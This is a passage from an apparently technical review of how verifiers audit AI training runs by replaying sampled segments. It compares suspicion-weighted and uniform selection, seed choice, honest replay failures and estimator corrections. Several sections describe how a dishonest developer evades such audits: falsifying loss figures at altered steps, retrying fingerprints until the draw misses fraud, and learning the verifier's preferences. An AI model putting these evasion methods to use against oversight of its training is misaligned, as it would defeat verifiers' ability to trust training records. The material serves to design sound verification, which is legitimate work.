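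Fraud is still profitable in both cases. To remove the profit, the verifier would need about 31 replays, or a fine of about 13.4 units with 20 replays. The auditor can't raise the fine without limit, however. Blocki and colleagues include a cost for severe punishments because an employer that threatens staff with heavy penalties may lose productivity.

Like the weights for election audits, these depend on what the cheater could gain and not on how suspicious a segment looks.

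By the same reasoning, segments where replay is less reliable need to be replayed more often. If a segment is replayed with probability π, and replay exposes an invalid segment with probability d, then making the cheater indifferent between equally valuable segments requires π × d to be the same for each. A verifier who trusted fixed priors would instead rank segments by prior probability times d, and so replay segments less often where replay is less reliable.

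*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several inspections, some of which may be suitable only for certain targets. This could apply to a verifier with two types of chip, each able to replay only the segments originally trained on that type. The paper uses a known result to turn any workable set of inspection probabilities into a random choice among complete assignments of inspections to targets. If any chip can replay any segment, a verifier can choose any inclusion probabilities that add up to s and still replay exactly s segments every time. However, the adversary in both models attacks only one target, so the results don't directly cover a developer who falsifies many segments.

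In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study applicants who may lie to get a larger benefit. The auditor can fix an audit probability for each possible claim in advance, or wait to see how many people make each claim and then set the probabilities. Under the paper's assumptions, waiting gives the auditor no advantage. This result doesn't justify ignoring individual reports, because a fixed plan can still audit some claims more often than others.

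The closest equivalent in replay would be choosing between score thresholds fixed before training and thresholds based on the median of the finished run. But Das and colleagues assume that no single applicant can change the overall pattern of claims. A developer who supplies every figure in a record can move the median, which is another reason to prefer thresholds fixed in advance.

Research on airport screening is more favourable to profiling. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* finds that the best profiling arrangement does at least as well as no profiling, even when attackers can game the profiler. But in its model, every passenger goes through either a screening device or a physical inspection, regardless of how the profiler classifies them. A verifier who can replay only ten of 200 segments leaves most of them unchecked, so a low suspicion score protects a cheater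 much more than it does in the airport model.

### Rounding at small budgets

A rule that reserves a fifth of the replays for uniform draws may leave none when the budget is small. Xia and colleagues assign four fifths of the replays, rounded up to a whole number, to the high-scoring group. A budget of ten replays leaves two for uniform draws, budgets of five to nine leave one, and budgets of one to four leave none. With four replays, for example, four fifths is 3.2, which rounds up to four.

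With no uniform draws, a cheater who keeps the fraud out of the group faces no risk of detection, even though the stated rule includes a random component. The verifier can avoid this by rounding the uniform part up instead, so that a budget of four gives three draws from the group and one from the rest. The verifier then has a 2.5% chance of detecting fraud when a run of 200 segments contains five well-hidden invalid ones.

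Alternatively, the verifier can decide separately for each replay, with a one-in-five chance of drawing uniformly. This keeps the average share of uniform draws at one in five for any replay budget. With four replays, there is a 59% chance of at least one uniform draw, and the developer can't know beforehand whether there will be one. With a single replay, rounding up the number of uniform draws would rule out a suspicion-weighted draw, while deciding by chance still allows either kind.

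## What tests of a mixed rule found

How much a mixed rule gains depends on how well its score places invalid segments in the high-scoring group, and measuring that requires real training runs with known fraud in them. To create such runs, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned open language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on a public set of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. At chosen steps, they skipped the weight update in some runs and multiplied the learning rate by four in others. They then scored every step on its loss change and weight change and gave four fifths of the draws to the top 15%, the high-scoring group.

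### How many altered steps reached the group

The six longest runs, three for each kind of fraud, used the larger model and had 200 steps each, five of them altered. The high-scoring group in each run held 30 steps. A ranking no better than chance would have placed about two of the 15 altered steps for each kind of fraud in these groups.

It contained nine for the quadrupled learning rate, three in each of the three runs, and one for skipped updates.

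Xia and colleagues also report the AUC of each ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one (0.5 for guessing). The AUCs were 0.823, 0.767 and 0.729 for the learning-rate runs, and 0.598, 0.665 and 0.421 for the skipped-update runs. In the run with an AUC of 0.598, skipped updates scored slightly above average, but none reached the top 15%. Because a ranking can have an AUC above 0.5 and still capture nothing, a verifier choosing a score should look at capture in the group it will draw from.

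The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of the gap between the two frauds. In these runs the rate fell along a cosine curve from its maximum to almost zero. If the weight change follows the rate, honest updates are large at the start and tiny at the end. The zero weight change of a skipped update is then no further from the median weight change than the honest updates of the first few steps are. A quadrupled rate stands out early, but in the last third of the run it is still below the rate the run started with.

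Two shorter runs fit this explanation. When Xia and colleagues trained the smaller model for 100 steps and quadrupled the learning rate at every twentieth step, the group included two of the five altered steps. When they quadrupled it at every tenth step, the group included five of the ten. Dividing each weight change by the scheduled learning rate might bring both frauds nearer the top of the ranking, but Xia and colleagues did not try this.

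### Draws needed for a 90% chance

Capture determines how many steps the verifier has to draw. The table gives the fewest draws that give at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step when five of 200 steps are altered. The table's simulated and smoothed cases come from separate calculations by Xia and colleagues.

| Case | Altered steps in the group | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform selection | – | 74 |
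| Simulated fraud that is easy to see | 5 of 5 | 13 |
| Quadrupled learning rate, all three runs | 3 of 5 | 19 |
| Skipped updates, one run | 1 of 5 | 33 |
| Skipped updates, two runs | 0 of 5 | 92 |
| Altered steps with smoothed figures | 0 of 5 | 92 |

For the learning-rate fraud, the mixed rule needs about a quarter as many draws as uniform selection. When capture is zero, meaning that none of the fraudulent steps are in the suspicious group, it needs about 25% more draws than uniform selection. In that case, a verifier with 92 draws replays all 30 steps in the group and finds nothing, then uses the other 62 draws on the remaining 170 steps.

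Capturing a single step lowers the requirement from 92 to 33, so the result for skipped updates depends heavily on where one step happened to rank. Three runs are too few to estimate that result reliably. The altered steps were also in the same positions in every run, so the three learning-rate results support one another less than they appear to.

With ten draws, the mixed rule's chance of selecting a skipped update averaged 13.6% over the three runs, compared with 22.8% under uniform selection.

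### Selecting an altered step and covering it

All these figures are for selecting an altered step directly. Replay can also cover an altered step while running from a checkpoint to a later target.

Xia and colleagues calculated the chance of covering at least one skipped update this way, with ten draws and a checkpoint every five steps.

| Skipped-update run | Selected directly, mixed rule | Covered by replay, mixed rule |
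|---|---|---|
| First | 5.15% | 15.05% |
| Second | 30.45% | 54.89% |
| Third | 5.15% | 37.71% |
| Uniform selection, any run | 22.83% | 55.00% |

Covering helps both rules, but uniform selection still does at least as well as the mixed rule in every run. Even in the run with a captured step, the mixed rule only matches uniform selection. The first and third runs have the same capture and the same chance of direct selection, yet their coverage differs by more than 20 points. Coverage depends on whether high-scoring honest steps lie just after the altered ones and before the next checkpoint. The split-budget formula does not account for this.

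This kind of covering doesn't help when the altered step is the last one before a checkpoint. Every altered step was in that position in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs that Xia and colleagues used to measure audit time.

### Audit time

Xia and colleagues tested whether fewer draws save time by training the smaller model for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five, once honestly and three times with alterations. From the altered runs, they calculated the smallest budget that would give each rule at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step. They then timed audits with those budgets on the honest run. The verifier has to finish every check on an honest run, but it stops at the first failure on an altered one, so the length of that audit depends partly on luck.

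| Fraud used to set the budget | Altered steps in the group | Uniform draws and median time | Mixed-rule draws and median time | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled rate at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 draws, 265 s | 12 draws, 135 s | −49% |
| Quadrupled rate at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 draws, 189 s | 6 draws, 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 draws, 265 s | 46 draws, 365 s | +38% |

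In a hypothetical case with ten altered steps, none of them in the group, the budget rose from 20 draws to 32 and the time increased by 54%.

In the first row, the verifier made 68% fewer draws, but the audit took only 49% less time. Loading the model takes the same time however few steps the verifier checks. Some draws also take longer than others. To check a target's loss change, the verifier needs the loss of the step before it. If the target comes just after a checkpoint, the verifier must also replay the whole previous interval, for a total of six steps, while a target one place later takes only two.

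Overlap between targets also affects how much replay a smaller sample saves. This verifier handled each target separately, even when two lay between the same pair of checkpoints. Checking all 100 steps of the run took 395 steps of replay. A better program would replay each stretch once, but that would help the larger sample more, because its targets overlap more often. Leaving aside the extra checks on preceding losses, 37 randomly scattered targets would take about 70 steps of replay and 12 would take about 31, so cutting the draws by 68% would cut the replay by only 55%.

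The full check of 395 steps took 766 seconds, or about 1.9 seconds a step. At that speed, a straight replay of all 100 steps would take about 194 seconds and catch every invalid step. The uniform audit with 37 draws took 265 seconds and missed the altered steps up to a tenth of the time. The mixed rule's 49% saving in this row is relative to that uniform audit, which is a poor choice for a job this short. Compared with the straight replay, the mixed rule saves about 30%. Sampling would have a much clearer advantage over full replay in a run of many thousands of steps.

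The timings were also noisy. Most are medians of three audits, and the jobs shared processors and storage with other jobs. In a separate test with only two draws, the three audits took 45, 245 and 250 seconds. The slower two took nearly as long as the median uniform audit with 37 draws, even though replaying two targets takes at most 12 steps. The direction of the results is believable because it follows from the number of draws, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

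Xia and colleagues also ran one audit of each altered run under each rule, and every audit rejected the record. The mixed rule reached its first failure sooner on the two learning-rate runs (87 seconds versus 109, and 50 versus 83) but later on the run with skipped updates (161 versus 118). With a single draw per rule, these times provide little evidence about detection rates.

### Smoothed figures and simulated fraud

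In the runs above, the records contained the true loss and weight change at every altered step. A developer who knows the suspicion score can report false values instead. Xia and colleagues tested this by replacing the reported figures at the altered steps with smoothed values and resealing the records. Capture fell to zero, and the mixed rule needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for uniform selection.

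This was an offline calculation in which Xia and colleagues, who knew which steps they had altered, edited the loss figures for those steps directly. It did not test a developer trying to beat a verifier that adjusts its score in response. It does show that a cheater has little to do beyond falsifying the loss figures at the altered steps. Those steps already fail when the verifier replays them, so the false figures add no new invalid steps. A cheater who skips updates may not need to falsify the figures at all, since two of the three runs had zero capture with truthful ones.

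The most favourable numbers in the paper come from simulations. Xia and colleagues generated artificial records for 200-step runs in which poisoned batches, skipped updates and changed learning rates all strongly affected the score. Nearly every altered step was in the high-scoring group, and the number of draws needed for a 90% chance of catching one fell by a factor of 5.5 to 7. They also simulated a fraud that does not show up in the recorded figures.

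| Altered steps among 200 | Uniform selection | Mixed rule, visible fraud | Mixed rule, traceless fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 33 | 183 |
| 5 | 74 | 13 | 92 |
| 10 | 41 | 7 | 65 |
| 20 | 21 | 3 | 48 |

Results from real training support only part of this. Catching the learning-rate fraud took 19 draws, reasonably close to the 13 predicted in simulation. In the simulation, skipped updates were as visible as the other frauds, but in two of the three real runs they behaved like frauds that leave no trace.

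The last column also shows that a bad score slows the mixed rule more, compared with uniform selection, when the fraud is larger. With one altered step, the mixed rule needs three more draws than uniform selection. With 20, it needs more than twice as many draws as uniform selection, because uniform selection finds a fraud that large quickly, while the mixed rule first works through a group that contains few of the altered steps.

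The group still contained all five visible altered steps when it was narrowed from the top 15% to the top 5%, and the simulated verifier then needed only three draws for a 90% chance of finding one. Xia and colleagues kept 15% for their main experiments.

### Budgets set without knowing the fraud

To set each budget in these tests, Xia and colleagues counted the altered steps, looked up how many were in the group and then calculated the number of draws. A real verifier has to choose the number of draws without knowing either count.

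Suppose a verifier uses 12 draws, the budget that gave a 91.5% chance of detecting a fraud with five quadrupled learning rates in a 100-step run. If the developer instead skipped five updates and none of them is in the suspicious group, only two of the 12 draws can find them, and the chance of detection falls to 10.9%. Twelve uniform draws would have a 48% chance of detecting either fraud. The halved audit time therefore depends on the verifier correctly guessing what kind of fraud to expect. Xia and colleagues list setting budgets without labelled fraud as future work.

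The 7-billion-parameter audit gives a small example of why the uniform draws matter. The skipped update at step 51 was among the ten targets only because one of the two uniform draws had picked it. The verifier never reached step 51 because it had already rejected the record at step 35.

The runs were also short, at 100 or 200 steps, and all used LoRA fine-tuning. A complete checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model was about 61 megabytes, and the verifier could restore one already in memory in a tenth of a second. When developers train every weight of a model that size, each checkpoint takes up tens of gigabytes, so they save checkpoints less often and each replay covers more steps.

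The verifier required every replayed step to match the record bit for bit. Xia and colleagues achieved this for all 2,100 steps they replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only with the same type of chip and the same software as in training. Exact matching needed slower, fully repeatable calculations. Together with the record-keeping, these lengthened training of the 7-billion-parameter models by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts. This slowdown is the same under any selection rule. A verifier with different chips would have to tolerate small mismatches. It might then miss a skipped update near the end of a cosine schedule, even when replaying that step, because skipping an update that late changes the weights very little.

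### Other comparisons

Few other studies compare selection rules, and most of those deal with something other than suspicious training segments. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about verifying a form of training designed to protect individuals' data, describes checking the more valuable phases of a run more often, but in all its experiments, every step has the same probability of being checked.

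*SciCheck* tested random replay with and without its statistical judge. For two of its three network types, adding the judge did not change the overall accuracy of ten random replays. For the third, it lowered accuracy slightly by rejecting more honest runs. The replays caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted labels, but those frauds altered every step, so any choice of segments would have exposed them. Because the judge doesn't choose segments, these results are only indirect evidence about selection.

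*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) provides a better case for targeted checks. Its system for auditing fine-tuning divides a run by layer as well as by step, so a client can recompute one group of layers over a few steps. A provider who poisons the training data has to alter the blocks where data enters the model. If a fraud replaces a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks at random gives a 35.9% chance of detection. Checking at a 10% rate and choosing only input blocks gives a 97.8% chance. Both figures were calculated, not measured in actual audits.

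This kind of targeting relies on where a given fraud must happen rather than on suspicion scores. The provider cannot disguise that location by reporting ordinary figures, but it can switch to another fraud. A client who checks only input blocks, for example, cannot detect edits to the weights in a later layer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes that the provider doesn't know the client's priorities when it commits to the records.

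Two further comparisons concern inference, where the verifier checks some of a finished model's layers as it answers a query. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, ranked layers by how strongly the model's output depends on their weights. When half the layers were checked, choosing the highest-ranked ones covered 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than choosing at random, averaged over three models. The highest-ranked layers will always cover more of the total, so this gap measures how unequal the layers are, not how much fraud the rule would catch. The random figures also seem to reflect lucky draws, since a random half should cover 50% on average but covered 79.3% for one model. Wang's rule, too, requires that the provider not know which layers the auditor will pick, unless the auditor is content with only a chance of detection.

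Only Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, tested a mixed rule against an opponent who knows it. Their verifier scores layers by their influence on the output. With probability γ it checks the highest-value set of layers within its budget, and otherwise it checks a random set within that budget. The opponent, here the provider, knows the scores, the budget and γ, and tampers where a check is least likely. When the verifier chooses purely at random, the provider instead attacks the most influential layers.

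| Probability γ of checking the high-value set | Attacks that escape | Attacks that escape and change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| 0.25 | 22.9% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.75 | 62.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 4.0% |

As the verifier concentrates on the influential layers, more attacks escape but fewer of them do any harm, because the provider has to attack layers that hardly affect the answer. An even mixture achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction in harmful escapes and gives every layer at least half the chance of inspection it would have under the purely random rule.

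At γ = 1, that protection is gone. The 4% figure comes from one family of attacks, in which most tampering outside the high-value set happened not to change the output. A provider could search the layers outside that set for a harmful change and make it without risk of detection, so Baser and colleagues describe their results as evidence about these attacks and not as a proof.

The result does not carry over directly to suspicion scores for training segments, because a developer can lower those scores by reporting false figures. Baser and colleagues calculate their scores from the weights of the agreed model, which the verifier holds, so a provider can avoid inspection only by giving up most of the benefit of cheating.

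## Running the selection: what to publish, when to draw and how to follow up

Before training starts, the verifier has to decide how much of the selection rule to tell the developer. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the parties register nearly all of it, including the weight of each signal and the source of the random seed. By contrast, AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, lets a client keep its priorities secret and change them at any time.

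### Publishing or hiding the rule

AFTUNE is designed for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they never see. The provider sends the client fingerprints of the values at the edges of each block of layers and steps. When the client picks a block, a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a processor whose software outsiders can verify) recomputes it on the provider's premises and returns only the result. The provider may know the whole procedure, but not which blocks a particular client will pick.

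A client can therefore concentrate on the fraud it fears most, for example by checking only input blocks if it is worried about poisoned data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 input blocks. Checking a tenth of the input blocks would catch it 90% of the time. If the model's layers form eight groups, checking only those blocks takes about an eighth of the work of checking a tenth of all blocks, with the same chance of detection.

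This only works while the priorities stay secret, which is hard because staff know them, the client may use them again on the next job, and every request for a block shows the provider another choice. A verifier should therefore calculate its guarantee as if the developer had read the rule. For example, if the verifier decides separately about each segment and gives every one at least a 5% chance of replay, it will catch a run with 20 invalid segments at least 64% of the time, even if the developer knows the rule. Keeping the priorities secret may raise that figure.

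The developer also has reasons to want a fixed rule. Replays reveal data and settings, so an inspector with a free choice could pick the segments most likely to expose the developer's newest methods, or the hardest ones to reproduce if the inspector wanted the run to fail the check. If the parties have agreed on a rule, the developer can object when the inspector departs from it.

The verifier can keep the rule secret during training and still be held to it. It writes down the full rule before training, gives the developer only a fingerprint of the text, and reveals the text after the audit. The developer can't plan around a rule it hasn't read, but can confirm afterwards that the verifier followed it. Neither AFTUNE nor Xia and colleagues' scheme does this. The parties can still agree openly on the number of replays and each segment's minimum chance of being replayed. Each secret rule works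 only once, because the developer will have read it before the next run.

### Choosing the seed

A program turns a random seed into a list of segments. The same seed, rule and scores always produce the same list, so anyone who can choose the seed can choose the segments.

In Xia and colleagues' full protocol, the seed combines the first beacon value published after the seal with the last fingerprint in the chain of records. The developer can repeat the draw to check that the verifier didn't pick the segments by hand, and the verifier can prove the same thing to a third party. Both have to trust that the beacon's operators didn't leak or manipulate the value.

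A seed computed from the seal alone would be unsafe, because the developer could work out the draw before submitting the seal, change the random padding in the fingerprints, and try again until the draw missed every invalid segment. If half of 200 segments are invalid, ten uniform draws miss them all about once in 1,300 tries. Each try requires some new fingerprints but no training, so the developer could practically make that many.

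A beacon prevents this only if the developer gets one try. Xia and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if the developer can choose between several seals, or several beacon values, after seeing the results. So the verifier has to acknowledge a single seal at a recorded time, and the rule has to specify in advance which beacon value will count. Their 7-billion-parameter prototype didn't test this, because its verifier used random numbers from its own computer. They did use a public beacon in a separate 20-step test, where the three steps drawn included the forged one.

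In Zhao and colleagues' basic scheme, the developer posts the fingerprints, and the verifier then draws the segments using its own secret. The verifier doesn't need to trust an outside service, and the developer can't predict the draw. But the developer also can't check that the draw was random, since a hand-picked list would look the same. That may be acceptable to a provider dealing with a regular client. In a treaty, a state accused of cheating could claim that the inspector had deliberately chosen unstable segments, and the inspector would have no way to disprove it.

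When there are several verifiers, Zhao and colleagues have each of them broadcast a random number and combine the numbers into a seed. Because the verifiers send these numbers openly, the last one to send can see the others and try different values until the draw suits a dishonest developer. The standard remedy is for every verifier to publish a fingerprint of its number first and reveal the number only when all the fingerprints are in. The parties also need a rule for when a verifier then refuses to reveal its number, such as replacing the missing number with a beacon value.

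A single verifier can use the same method by committing to a secret number before training and later combining it with the beacon value. The developer then can't predict the draw even if the beacon value leaks early, and the verifier can't change its number to get a different draw.

### Selecting during training or afterwards

If the client starts auditing before training ends, the provider can see when the trusted environment runs and on which blocks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* warns that this reveals how often the client checks and whether it prefers certain blocks. The provider can then adjust how much it tampers and where.

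A developer can quickly notice a strong preference for high-scoring segments. Suppose a verifier takes four fifths of its draws from the top 15% of scores. After 20 draws, the developer will have seen about 16 high-scoring segments, compared with about three under uniform selection. The developer may not know the exact formula, but it has learned that it should make the remaining invalid segments look ordinary.

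*Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests that a client who has to audit during training should change strategies often, so that the provider's observations go out of date, or draw uniformly to avoid revealing a preference. Uniform draws still reveal how often the verifier checks, but they give the provider no reason to move the fraud between segments. That makes them suitable for a system such as the one in *Training Witnesses*, which decides after each update whether to replay it. A client who wants to target particular blocks should wait until training is over, when the provider has committed to every block and can't use anything it learns.

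If the audit waits until training ends, a client who finds fraud has already lost the training time, and the provider has to store all the evidence until then. With an 8-billion-parameter model and blocks of four layers by eight steps, AFTUNE stored 146 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The parties could instead divide the run into stages. The provider would seal each stage, have it audited and then delete most of the evidence. But a provider who still has stages left to train can learn from the earlier audits, so staging suits uniform draws better than weighted ones.

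Selecting segments after training also protects only the current run. A provider who sees which segments a client chose on one job can use that knowledge on the next, and so can a state that the same inspectors visit every few months.

### When honest segments fail replay

Segments with odd signals may also be the hardest to reproduce. In Jia and colleagues' 2021 tests, for example, replay error rose sharply at the highest learning rate. Lower rates made little difference, so the result is only weak evidence of what might happen around a loss spike in a large language model.

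If the effect is real, favouring odd segments raises the risk of rejecting an honest run. Suppose an honest segment fails replay 2% of the time if it is among the 30 highest-scoring of 200 segments, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Drawing ten segments uniformly would then wrongly reject about 4% of honest runs. Drawing eight from the high-scoring group and two from the rest would wrongly reject about 15%.

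*OVIG* measures honest mismatches in more detail. Its verifier replays an interval, then computes the gradient on the same batch of data at both its own final weights and the developer's. The researchers repeated training on ten GPU models to learn how far apart the two gradients can be when everyone is honest. They set limits at a range of percentiles, because the average discrepancy can be small even when a few entries differ greatly.

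Honest differences were usually largest early in training, so a limit based on late steps could reject honest early steps. *OVIG* bases its limit on the first 100 steps, which is safer for the developer but leaves more slack than necessary later. For an actual audit, it also triples the limit.

The table gives the highest rate of false rejection in each group of tests. The last column is calculated for an audit that replays ten intervals and rejects the run if any of them fails.

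| Honest test | Limit | Intervals wrongly rejected | Honest runs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings as in calibration | Original | 0.433% | 4.3% |
| Different trained layers or input length | Tripled | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Different verifier GPU | Tripled | 0% | 0% |
| Different dataset | Tripled | 1.1% | 10.5% |

The dataset result came from using a limit calibrated on mathematics problems to check training on general instructions. Using a limit calibrated on general instructions to check training on mathematics problems produced no false rejections. *OVIG* assumes a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for a whole audit in calculating the deposit a provider must post, and the failed dataset transfer would produce about 20 times that rate. The verifier should therefore recalibrate when the data change, particularly if one failed interval costs the provider its payment and part of its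 deposit.

*OVIG* also tested how much a wider tolerance helps a cheating provider, who secretly nudges a 4-billion-parameter language model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within the verifier's tolerance. None of these attacks succeeded when the verifier compared weights after every step, but all of them did when it compared weights only every 2,000 steps, with a tolerance wide enough for the extra drift. Comparing gradients instead of weights stopped the attacks at both intervals. In unstable stretches of training, shortening the segments is therefore better than widening the tolerance on the weights, if the developer has saved enough checkpoints.

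The verifier can also replay a failed segment several times on different chips. If the replays differ from one another as much as they differ from the record, the mismatch is weak evidence of fraud. If they agree closely with one another but not with the record, the verifier has good reason to believe that the original computation went differently. The parties should agree beforehand on the number of replays and how to interpret them, so that neither can keep asking for more until it gets the result it wants.

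Exact reproducibility removes most of the problem. Donaghy and colleagues built software that gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, but its main matrix multiplications ran several times slower than in a standard setup. Even with exact reproducibility, an honest segment can fail if a faulty chip corrupted the original run. Such a fault may also cause a loss spike, so a verifier who favours spikes will find more of these honest failures than one who draws uniformly.

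### Asking for explanations and replaying more segments

Large honest runs contain too many spikes for the verifier to ask about each one. The verifier should ask when the record can't be replayed as it stands, for example because the data position jumps or the developer changed the training method without recording it. It should also ask about a restart if the log doesn't identify the checkpoint training resumed from. The developer can answer by pointing to a sealed checkpoint or log entry, which the verifier can check without replaying anything. A log produced after the draw is much weaker evidence, because by then the developer knows which segment was drawn.

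The developer also can't be allowed to withhold evidence. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, a missing checkpoint or data batch is grounds for rejection. Without this rule, a developer could claim to have lost the files for the segments that would fail.

Replaying neighbouring segments is useful when it can help explain a failure. If the developer skipped work over a long stretch, the segments on either side will probably fail too. If the developer joined two runs or edited the weights once, the neighbours will pass, so the verifier shouldn't dismiss the failure because they do. When a spike starts just after a checkpoint, the verifier should also replay the segment before that checkpoint, because the cause may be there.

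If the developer blames a faulty machine, the verifier should replay other segments that used that machine, nearby or not. The numerical failures that Salpekar and colleagues recorded all came from a few machines, so a genuine fault should leave a similar pattern. If those replays pass, the explanation becomes less convincing, though a brief fault remains possible.

Follow-up replays need their own budget. Suppose a verifier plans five draws from the high-scoring group and five uniform draws in a run of 200 segments, but uses three of the uniform draws to investigate restarts. If the run contains five well-hidden invalid segments, the chance of catching at least one falls from 12.3% to 5.1%. A developer could deliberately cause this by adding a few harmless restarts. The verifier should therefore set a limit on follow-up replays in advance and complete the uniform draws before starting any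 of them. If it has more open questions than follow-up replays left, it can choose among the questions at random.

### Using audit results to improve the score

A verifier that audits many runs can learn whether its suspicion score works, but the raw results are misleading. Under weighted selection, the verifier mostly replays high-scoring segments, so most of the fraud it finds will be in those segments even if most of the fraud is elsewhere.

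The correction divides each finding by its inclusion probability. A segment with a 1% chance of replay counts as 100 segments, because for each one the verifier finds, it misses on average 99 others like it. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Suppose a verifier uses the split of eight and two draws on many runs, each with 200 segments, 30 of them in the high-scoring group. Across all the runs, it finds 23 invalid segments.

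| Location | Invalid segments found | Inclusion probability | Estimated number in all the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring group | 20 | 27.4% | 73 |
| Rest of the run | 3 | 1.04% | 288 |

By raw count, the score appears to capture 87% of invalid segments (20 of 23), but the corrected figure is 20% (73 of 361). The corrected figure depends heavily on the three invalid segments found outside the group. It would have been 43% if the verifier had found one there, and 11% if it had found six.

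The correction works even if developers have falsified the figures behind the score, because the verifier still knows the probability it gave each segment. It can't work for segments with no chance of replay, so a verifier that uses only top-Q selection will never find out how much fraud lies outside the top ranks, however many runs it audits.

Uniform draws need no correction. Every segment is equally likely to be drawn, so the share of the invalid segments found that belong to the high-scoring group directly estimates capture. To get a uniform sample, the verifier has to make these draws first, from the whole run. In Xia and colleagues' rule, the uniform draws come second and exclude segments already drawn from the high-scoring group, so they contain too few high-scoring segments. Reversing the order hardly affects detection. With five invalid segments, the chance of catching at least one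 changes from 64.0% to 64.4% if three are in the high-scoring group, and from 5.15% to 4.95% if none is.

The verifier also has to finish the planned draws after a segment fails, rather than stop at the first failure as Xia and colleagues' verifier did. If it checks the high-scoring segments first and then stops, it will seldom reach the fraud that the score missed, and the score will look better than it is. Follow-up replays should be left out of the calculation because the verifier didn't choose them at random.

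Tax authorities face the same problem. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study done with the US Internal Revenue Service, describes two kinds of audit. The agency audits a random sample of taxpayers from each of several groups to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also audits people it considers high-risk, to collect what they owe. The random audits can reveal kinds of evasion that the risk model misses.

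The study combined the two in one method that favours high-risk taxpayers but gives everyone a known chance of selection, then uses those chances to correct the results. The method brought in about as much revenue as other methods of targeting while keeping the estimate of unpaid tax unbiased. A marketplace that audits thousands of fine-tuning jobs could do something similar. An inspector who sees a few large training runs a year would find too little fraud to measure capture this way, and would have to rely on test runs with planted fraud, which cover only the kinds of cheating the testers thought of.
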